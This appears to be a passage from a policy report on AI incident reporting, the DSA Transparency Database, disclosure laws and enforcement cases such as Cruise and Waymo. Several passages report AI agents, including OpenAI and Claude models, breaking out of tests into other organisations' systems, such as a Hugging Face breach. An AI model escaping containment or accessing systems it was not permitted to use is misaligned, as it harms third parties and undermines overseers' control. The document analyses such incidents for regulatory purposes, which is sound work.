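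The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because most arguments against a wide threshold are objections to long reports. A company could send a full account of each serious incident and one line for each near miss, giving the date, the model, the type of failure and what stopped it. Officials would count the near misses, investigate a random few and ask for details when one type became more common. At five minutes a line, the 300 weekly near misses in the illustration would take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. Companies would also find it easier to write one line than to hide a near miss, and the line would reveal little to an attacker.

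Internal testing needs a different rule, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on a model's commercial stage, not on what the model has done. A simple rule would make a test reportable if the model gained access to a system that its developer didn't own, whether or not the model was on sale. That would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three cases without requiring companies to report the thousands of tests in which a model misbehaves inside a contained environment, as intended.

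### What authorities have received so far

Very little about these reports is public. The Commission has confirmed OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face and its report on the wiki, both times through a spokesperson answering journalists. It has not published a running total, and confidentiality rules keep the reports themselves secret. Since 4 November 2025 there has been a standard template for reports on the most capable models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, so the AI Office should at least be able to compare the reports it receives.

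It is also unclear how promptly companies report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the wiki report arrived. The events took place in the spring, and the confirmation came in September. Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they intend to take.

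The only visible use of a company's disclosures came when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Hardwareluxx reports that it isn't known whether these were simple requests, which the companies could decline, or formal decisions. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act by either company.

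California will probably publish the first regular figures. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of incidents reported by developers and the public, without naming the companies. The law's threshold for a reportable incident is so high that the summary could be almost empty, even after a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations.

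## Publishing records for everyone to inspect

The European Commission keeps companies' reports of serious AI incidents confidential, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), makes records of online platforms' individual decisions public. When a platform deletes a video, hides a product or suspends an account, it must send the user a "statement of reasons" and send a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. Software makes many of these decisions without human involvement. The experiment with Chinese factories showed that public data can prompt regulators to act once somebody uses the data, so it matters whether these records are good enough to use.

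In early September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 platforms, which marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Most of the statements concern shopping. Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a set of charts on an analyst's website, shows Google Shopping filing hundreds of millions of statements about delisted products in a month. Database-wide averages therefore mostly describe Google Shopping, so a reader interested in hate speech or children's safety has to look at each platform separately.

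### What a platform has to submit

A statement is a form that mixes fixed answers with free text. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields:

| Question | How the platform answers |
|---|---|
| What did it do? | A fixed list, such as removing or demoting content, stopping payments or suspending an account |
| Why? | "Illegal" or "against our terms", one of 16 categories, and an explanation of up to 2,000 characters |
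| What facts did it rely on? | Free text of up to 5,000 characters |
| Who raised the issue? | A user, a "trusted flagger" (an officially recognised expert body), another notifier or the platform itself |
| Was it automated? | Detection: yes or no. Decision: fully, partially or not automated |
| Where and when? | The countries affected, the date of the content and the date of the decision |
| In what language was the content? | Optional |

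Platforms with many statements send them by software, up to 100 at a time, and others can fill in a web form. The database rejects a statement that lacks a required answer or uses an option that isn't on the list, but these checks don't establish whether the answers are true.

The DSA requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The public can see each statement from the day after it arrives. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone can search a statement for six months and download it in daily files for 18 months. The Commission then archives the files and keeps only totals online, for five years. On that schedule, the files from the June 2024 European elections should have left the public site by the end of 2025.

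The database leaves out the moderated content and any personal data, which the platform must remove before filing. It also leaves out instructions for appealing, because the Commission considers them relevant only to the user concerned.

### Two sets of figures from the same companies

Large platforms must also publish totals every six months, and these should match the number of statements they filed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the totals from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU with their 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, the first period in which every company had to use the same report template. The table counts actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms.

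| Platform | In the database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

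YouTube's statements cover less than 1% of the actions in its own report. For advertisements, which YouTube reports separately, the two figures are close, at 49.0 million and 48.3 million. The shortfall looks more like a missing connection between two computer systems than concealment, since YouTube published the larger number of actions itself.

X filed about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content. In nearly all of them, X says it reviewed AI-generated media by hand and acted on it the same day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. X's six-monthly report was among the best of the eight, so separate teams may produce the statements and the report. X was the slowest to file, with a median delay of 30.9 days after the decision. TikTok's median was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the same day.

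An earlier test looked at one platform in more depth. For *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked Instagram's first four reports against the database, against each other and against their own subtotals. The numbers of accounts that Instagram had closed did not agree in any period:

| Instagram's report | Closures in the report | Closures in the database |
|---|---|---|
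| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

The gap changes direction in the fourth report, so simple under-reporting to the database can't explain it. The gap is partly due to record-keeping. Instagram acknowledged in its risk assessment that it generated some statements afterwards from logging systems, not directly from the moderation process, and its outside auditor raised a similar concern.

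The subtotals were also uninformative. Instagram's first report listed 76.3 million removals, of which 71.4 million fell outside the named categories. Sekwenz and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, but the total was labelled "including other violations", which suggests that Instagram left the remainder unexplained rather than adding incorrectly. By the fourth report the total had fallen to 6.8 million, and Instagram didn't explain the drop.

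Instagram's figures for its own-initiative actions in late 2025 differ by only about 5%, which shows that close agreement is possible. This doesn't prove that Instagram fixed the earlier problem with account closures, which are a different measure.

### What the format leaves to the platforms

Companies using the same form can mean different things by the same answer. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. Pinterest filed 99% of its decisions as partially automated, though it described very high levels of full automation in its report. The database's overall figure of 43% therefore depends partly on how each company interprets "fully".

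In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) studied 439 million statements from the database's first four months. They found that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across Europe and that automated decisions were faster. They could not tell whether moderation worked worse in less common languages, because platforms don't have to report the language of the content.

Such gaps can make a study inconclusive. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) used 1.58 billion statements collected from March to October 2024 to see whether platforms had changed their moderation around the European elections. It looked at the daily number of statements, the time between posting and decision, and sudden peaks, and found no meaningful change. Either the platforms made no large adjustments or the format of the statements concealed them. One peak came from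 TikTok, which suspended a mass of accounts on 10 May, a month before the vote. Its statements were so generic that the researchers could not tell whether the accounts were connected to the elections.

### Ten questions for a single decision

Totals can agree even when the individual records are useless to a reader. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, starts from what someone should be able to do with the record of a decision: explain it, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. From these uses Brandes derives ten questions that the record must answer. The database's format does as follows:

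| How well the format answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| In full (4) | On what material did someone decide? Who or what decided? Under which rule, and how did it apply? What was the result, where and for how long? |
| In part (2) | What was the claim, and who made it? What does the decision not establish? |
| Not at all (4) | Why was the matter open to doubt? What must stay true for the decision to hold? Could someone repeat it? Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it? |

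The answer about challenges is missing deliberately, because the user receives that information privately. Free text could supply the other missing answers, so Brandes checked one statement from each of 25 platforms, drawn in a random order fixed beforehand. The free text touched on any of the four missing questions in only two statements. In one, the platform called the user "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least signals doubt. In the other, a rental site told a host that updating some registration details would lift the restriction.

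The form does have a field for explaining why an item broke the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements didn't give the reason in any free text. The best explanation was for a browser extension, which the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. One of the worst statements had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts. In another, the platform said it had entered the date of the decision as the date of the content so that the form would go through.

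The sample is small, and nearly all of it comes from one day. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes was the only person who checked the grades. Brandes also knew the database's format before writing the ten questions. Under a stricter reading of the grading rules, 24 of the 25 statements did not explain why the item broke the rule, so the exact number is uncertain, but the weakness is clear under either reading.

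Better questions would not guarantee true answers. Brandes wrote a record of a decision on which reviewers had disagreed, then rewrote it to show them as unanimous. The false version passed every automatic check. A reader could detect the lie only by comparing that version with a record the decision-maker had not written. Zhao proved that the logs of AI agents have the same limit.

### Three fallacies in AI disclosure laws

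Lawmakers have also begun to require public disclosures about AI models, mostly about their training data. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of this data on their websites, and the EU AI Act requires one for general-purpose models. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in such laws, which they call gaps.

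The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs to be able to ask about that book. AB 2013 requires developers to publish only a general description of their training data, including whether it contains any copyrighted work, as the data for every large model probably does.

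The *enforcement gap* is the lack of any check that companies fulfil their disclosure duties accurately. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. The likely penalty, under the state's general law on unfair competition, is at most $2,500 per violation, while the EU can fine a company millions of euros. An honest disclosure could also help a copyright owner to sue, so a developer may find it cheaper to say little and risk the penalty.

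Campaigners often call for "nutrition labels" for AI, but American food labels have a poor enforcement record. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These figures are old, and injunctions are only one enforcement tool. Still, the problems arose even though food labels have a standard format and the agencies employ many scientists. Food is also easier to check, since a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a tin, but nobody can yet reliably verify a summary of training data by examining the finished model.

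The *impact gap* remains even when a disclosure is informative and accurate, because people may be unable to act on it. If every leading model was trained on most of the internet, someone who objects to that has no leading alternative. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. When American law added sesame to the allergens that food labels must list, companies listed it on more products, since over-reporting carries little risk for them.

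Shen and colleagues recommend a common format, a single place to submit disclosures, and records designed for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for others. The Transparency Database already depends on intermediaries. Academics found the mismatches in its figures, which an ordinary user could hardly have done with billions of entries.

### Registers, incident databases and company pages

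Other public records differ mainly in what one entry describes and who writes it:

| Design | One entry describes | Who writes it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Transparency Database | One decision | The platform | The content, and proof that the entry is true |
| Register of public-sector algorithms | One system | The public body that uses it | The system's individual decisions |
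| AI incident database | One harmful event | Outside editors, mostly from published reports | Events that nobody publicised |
| Company transparency page | One model, or the company's practices | The company | Whatever the company prefers not to publish |

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of city algorithms in 2020, and the British government publishes similar records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. An entry typically covers a system's purpose, the data it uses and the team responsible. A resident could learn from an entry that the council uses software to decide which homes to inspect, but not how often it picks the wrong ones. The AI Act also provides for an EU-wide register of high-risk systems, with a non-public section for police and border uses.

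The main strength of incident databases is that they don't need the company's cooperation. The AI Incident Database, for instance, has an entry on the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. But its coverage depends on what becomes public. The three cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems became public only because Anthropic looked for them and disclosed them. A rise in entries may mean more harm, more use of AI or just more reporting.

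Company pages can appear fastest and contain the most technical detail, but the company decides how much to disclose, and OpenAI's early account of the same breach was brief. Outside scoring, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, puts some pressure on companies to disclose more. The index compares developers on a fixed list of indicators, ten of which concern data, although Shen and colleagues note that the intended effect of each indicator is unclear.

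### Designing a public record of AI decisions

An authority that wanted to publish the decisions of AI systems such as CV-scoring software would first have to decide which parts of the form should be fixed fields and which should be free text. Fixed answers are easy to count, but companies tend to overuse any vague option. In August 2026 the most common category in the Transparency Database was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", according to the European Commission. With free text, companies tend to paste the same wording into every entry.

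A form completed partly by software and partly by the company would work better. The software could fill in the details already in its log, such as the rule and its version, the date and the degree of automation. The company would add one sentence on the feature of the case that triggered the rule, such as "the CV lists no forklift licence". The authority could then publish how often each company sends exactly the same sentence, which would reveal boilerplate without anyone reading billions of entries.

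Publishing both single cases and totals costs more than publishing either alone, but researchers found YouTube's missing statements only because both existed. Even if the two agreed, both could be incomplete, since the same company writes them. Every statement already has an identifier that is unique within the platform. If the private notice to the user carried the same identifier, a consumer group could test for completeness as financial auditors do, by collecting 1,000 notices and counting how many were missing from the database.

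Someone also has to check accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues want software to test each six-monthly report before publication, which would catch missing fields and wrong codes. Only a person with access to the company's files can find a false reason, but this doesn't need many people. If 5% of a platform's statements gave a false reason, a random sample of 60 would include at least one 95% of the time. According to Maynard, 60 platforms file about 99.97% of all statements, so an authority could check a sample from each by reading 3,600 files, although American food regulators dropped this kind of sampling.

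Privacy limits what outsiders can judge. They can't tell whether a platform was right to delete a video without seeing it, so the DSA has a separate procedure through which researchers can request access to such material. Small operators find it harder to keep people anonymous. A statement without names is fairly anonymous on a platform with millions of users, but if an employer rejected three applicants in March, "no forklift licence" might identify one of them to warehouse staff. Such an employer could publish yearly totals and show individual cases only to the authority.

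Security is more often a reason to delay publishing information than to keep it secret permanently. A platform can publish its rule against spam without describing the pattern its filter looks for, and a company can describe a weakness in an agent after repairing it. Trade secrets are harder to assess because companies can claim them for almost anything. Deciding separately for each field in a record helps. A developer might reasonably refuse to publish its whole training dataset, but saying whether the dataset includes a particular book would reveal far less to competitors. Shen and colleagues think even this could be costly and might reveal something about how the developer works, and no current law requires it.

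## Using the same records for voluntary compliance and for enforcement

When a company files an incident report or publishes a record of a decision, other companies can learn from it and officials can use it to punish the company. People who study oversight disagree about whether one record can serve both purposes well.

### The case for one set of records

Measurement and enforcement can each make up for a weakness in the other. People who profit from breaking a rule can ignore a reading that has no consequence, as drivers ignored the speed trailer until a police car was parked beside it. Officials can't punish breaches they never see, and inspecting everyone would cost too much. If everyone can see the reading and knows that officials see it too, most people should correct themselves before officials have to act, and officials can then pursue the rest.

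The threat of a sanction should also make the record more accurate. A company has little reason to maintain a log that nobody will check, but a careless or false entry becomes a risk if officials may compare it with another source. Sharing one log also has an advantage over keeping a separate one for the regulator, because engineers use the shared log to find faults and falsifying it would make the company's own repairs harder.

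### The case against

Anyone who could lose a job or pay a fine because of a record has a reason to influence what goes into it, and can usually do so without lying. An engineer who knows that the word "failure" triggers an inquiry can write "unexpected result", finish the analysis a week later, or discuss the matter by phone and write nothing. A team that records a near miss also creates evidence against itself, so it ends up worse off than a team that stays silent. Authorities that use people's own notes to punish them will therefore get blander notes and learn less about the dangers they exist to prevent.

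*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea Philip Agre published in 1993 to trace how this happens. An organisation that wants a computer to track an activity must first divide it into units the computer can record. Staff then have to work in those units, and they adapt to the recording. Some companies, for example, count how often employees tap their badges at the office door. Employees who dislike the policy tap in, drink a coffee and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, so it records more about its staff but still doesn't know whether they are working.

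Much of the disagreement can be explained by how easily someone else could detect a false entry. The Chinese factories that faced public complaints showed no sign of tampering with their meters, which an outside contractor had installed. The trucking company in the Virginia crash could invent drivers because it controlled the accounts. The same record is more likely to work for both voluntary compliance and enforcement when the people it could incriminate don't write it.

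### What 100 practitioners reported

Chappidi and colleagues also surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Their answers give some support to both arguments:

| What respondents reported | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping had changed their organisation | 58 |
| It had changed the organisation for the better | 50 |
| Employees had changed their behaviour | 22 |
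| Employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
| The organisation had to record things it would prefer not to | 16 |
| The organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| The organisation kept records to comply with laws or regulations | 31 |

A regulator would welcome many of the changes in behaviour. Staff recorded orders and customer details more carefully, and one respondent said colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". The 23 reports of resistance are harder to interpret. Some respondents described people dodging the rules, but another said colleagues avoided the system because they weren't skilled with technology, which has nothing to do with fear of punishment.

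The paper also lists ways people may look compliant while undermining the system, such as adjusting the timing of entries, choosing favourable categories and falsifying records. The survey did not measure how often these happened. The nearest evidence is one respondent's account of people making "mass changes" to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit.

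The sample limits how far these figures can be generalised. The researchers recruited paid volunteers through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on their word that they worked with algorithmic systems. Most had no more than five years' experience in their roles, and each described a whole organisation from one position in it. Many would also be unaware of concealed evasion. Most importantly for this debate, the survey did not compare records that could lead to punishment with records that couldn't, so it can't show that the threat of punishment caused the resistance.

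More organisations used records to judge staff than to satisfy the law, so an engineer who softens an entry may be worried about a manager rather than a regulator. A legal promise not to fine the company would do little to reassure that engineer.

### Protecting people who report

Aviation has the best-known solution. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential accounts of near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author. If it learns of a violation some other way, it still waives the penalty, provided that the person reported the violation within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no violation on record from the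 previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

The main objection is that people could report a fault to protect themselves from punishment without fixing it. An AI regulator could address this by ending the protection if the company hadn't fixed the fault by an agreed date. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people didn't report it. And pilots want to survive the flights they report on, while an AI provider's mistakes mostly hurt other people.

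A related design gives learning and punishment to different bodies. The NTSB investigates American transport accidents but can't fine anyone, and parties to a lawsuit for damages can't use its reports as evidence. Witnesses therefore have less reason to fear talking to its investigators. But the separation is never complete, because prosecutors can ask the same witnesses the same questions. Investigators can also learn of an urgent danger that they have no power to stop, and victims may have to prove again what investigators already know.

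A company could apply the same separation internally by barring managers from using approval logs to rank staff. Chappidi and colleagues suggest such policies, but employees would have to trust the company to follow them.

### Small penalties first, larger ones for hiding

Graduated sanctions start with a warning or a question and become more severe if the problem continues. The mild first step makes it easier to admit a fault, and the prospect of harsher ones gives people a reason to take it seriously. But a company can accept early warnings without changing its behavior. Escalation also takes time, which matters when an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times a day. Because each sanction depends on earlier ones, a company with one breach on file has more to lose by reporting another.

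Legislators can also punish concealment more heavily than the event itself. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company R, and that hiding it costs C if anyone finds out, which happens with probability p. Hiding is the more expensive choice on average only if pC is greater than R, so C must be greater than R/p:

| Chance of discovery | Hiding must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the cost of reporting |
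| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

When discovery is unlikely, the penalty needed to deter companies from hiding problems soon exceeds what a court would consider proportionate. Heavy penalties for hiding problems can also discourage companies from looking for them, because a company that never investigates has no findings to hide.

Random checks raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter violations. They work well for testing reports that companies have filed, because a small sample will probably reveal any common omission. They are poor at finding rare events that nobody reported. Anthropic found three break-ins among more than 140,000 test runs, and an inspector who read a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 3% chance of seeing at least one. For such events, software has to search every run, and inspectors can then check the software.

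### Federal crash reports

American rules for driverless cars already use several of these designs. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), named companies must report a driverless car's crash within five days if it kills anyone, sends anyone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an air bag or requires a tow. Less serious crashes that damage property generally go into a monthly report. The deadline runs from when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint, so delaying its own investigation doesn't extend the deadline. A company can be fined up to $27,874 a day per violation for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

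NHTSA publishes the reports each month, but companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative, where a company would have to explain what its car did. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that these fields may include critical details.

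In May 2026, NHTSA declined requests to require reports of near misses or independent verification (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It said that both would add to companies' work and that verification would also delay reports. The agency checks for missing reports by reading police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, and said that it does not rely entirely on what companies tell it. These sources work well for collisions on public streets but would work less well for an AI agent doing office work, because its mistakes seldom lead to police reports.

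NHTSA found that companies' reports also listed some driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human, as fully automated, and vice versa. Because the errors go in both directions, they look more like confusion than a strategy to appear safer.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The most important test of these rules so far began in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

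The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* recounts what the company told NHTSA. At a video meeting the morning after the crash, Cruise staff described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording that showed it, but that part failed to play. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

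| When | Who acted | Sanction | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine, with a criminal charge suspended for three years | A false report |

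Both fines were for the reporting, not the crash. Cruise recalled and updated its software to address the fault. Concealment therefore cost more in fines than the crash did, as it should under this design, but $2 million is a small sum for a company owned by a carmaker. Losing its permits, a sanction based on both the fault and the reporting, did far more damage. Cruise paused its operations nationwide, and its chief executive and many other senior staff left. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and the competition.

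It is less clear why the account was incomplete. Cruise chose and paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, but the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead officials in those meetings. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", and connection problems probably interfered with showing it in three meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first impact. Cruise later admitted to the criminal charge, which alleged intent to impede or influence the investigation. The charge concerned the written report rather than the meetings, so the admission doesn't strictly contradict the firm's conclusion.

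Both critics and supporters of using one record for both purposes could cite this case. Critics could point out that staff who saw officials as opponents emphasised the facts that helped the company. Supporters could point out that the car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and that NHTSA discovered the omission after watching video it had requested. With only a written report, it might not have noticed. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for cooperating and publishing the investigation, which gives other companies some reason to come forward even if they left facts out at first.

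### Waymo's freeway ban

California rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report system failures, cars that stop and block the road, and hard braking, which can reveal near misses, in addition to collisions. The rules also added graduated sanctions. Since July, police have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the company must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can then demand information, or restrict the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. It can also suspend or revoke a permit.

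The rules include a form of live feedback. Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. A company whose cars enter the area anyway risks a restriction or suspension, so the message both guides the fleet and can be used as evidence against the company.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, encountered the ladder that autumn. The sequence began in spring, when its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways:

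- **May.** Waymo paused its freeway rides. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes the pause as voluntary.
- **June.** It recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct their software. Its report to the federal government described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).
- **July.** Freeway rides resumed.
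- **5 and 6 November.** Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A video of the second incident spread widely.
- **11 November.** The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The public learned of the order six days later.

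CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban doesn't cover city streets, whereas Cruise lost all its driverless permits at once. This difference is consistent with regulators being more lenient toward companies that are open about their faults, but it doesn't prove that openness helped Waymo. A woman was badly hurt in the Cruise case, while Waymo said that its construction zone incidents in November involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV's power to impose narrower restrictions was also new.

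Waymo also paused in other states, where California had no power to order it, which supports the view that enforcement prompts voluntary correction. But the company had also made the earlier pause, recall and software fix on its own, and they did not solve the problem. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Because voluntary compliance can fail even when a company is trying, the demand for evidence before the cars return may be the most useful part of the order.

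The federal crash reports would have missed both November incidents if no car hit anything, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact. NHTSA does learn of such events in other ways. In July it warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and firefighters, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Twelve days earlier, it had withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating these vehicles and sharing information about them, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The programme might have become a separate way to learn about the vehicles.

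### The European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic

General-purpose AI has no comparable history of enforcement. The Commission gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for breaking a provider's main duties as for giving the Commission false information, so it doesn't explicitly make concealment the more serious offence. For a large company, that maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover.

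The first formal cases may be close. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, over the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It had asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

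Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This could matter more to other companies than the dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. A company that discloses an incident on time may satisfy one duty while providing evidence that it neglected another.

### What an investigation teaches other companies

Anthropic's case is more troubling than OpenAI's for anyone who wants companies to come forward. Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI had little left to hide. Anthropic searched its own records and voluntarily disclosed its three cases. If Anthropic now faces a formal investigation, a competitor might reasonably decide not to search its own records. The Code of Practice wouldn't penalise that choice directly, because its reporting deadlines start only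 when a company becomes aware of an incident.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen spoke of agents that had escaped control at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The article mentions information requests only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The reason may simply be that their incidents were more serious.

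The case for investigating is also strong. If disclosure brought immunity, a company could run careless tests, break into other organisations' systems, publish an apology and face no penalty. The organisations whose systems the models entered never agreed to take part in the tests. The duty to assess risks also applied before anything went wrong, and officials can hardly enforce it if they ignore the clearest evidence that a company failed to meet it.

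Lower fines for companies that report their own breaches could reconcile these aims. Suppose a company would be fined 1% of its turnover if it reported an incident, and 3%, the maximum, if it hid the incident and the Commission found out. Counting fines alone, hiding would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below one in three. If the Commission halved the fine for companies that came forward, hiding would be cheaper only when that chance was below one in six. Competition authorities can go further and waive the fine entirely for the first cartel member to confess. That works partly because each member fears that another will confess first, and an AI company whose model has broken into somebody's server has a similar worry that the victim will report it first.

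A discount for reporting does nothing about companies that avoid searching their test records. The Commission could send every provider of a model with systemic risk the questions it sent OpenAI and Anthropic, and ask each how it had searched its records. There are probably no more than 15 such providers, so the work would be modest. A company that had not searched would have to admit it, and the Commission could treat the omission as a failure to assess risk. Anthropic would then have benefited from searching early, because its rivals would have to do the same work under a deadline.
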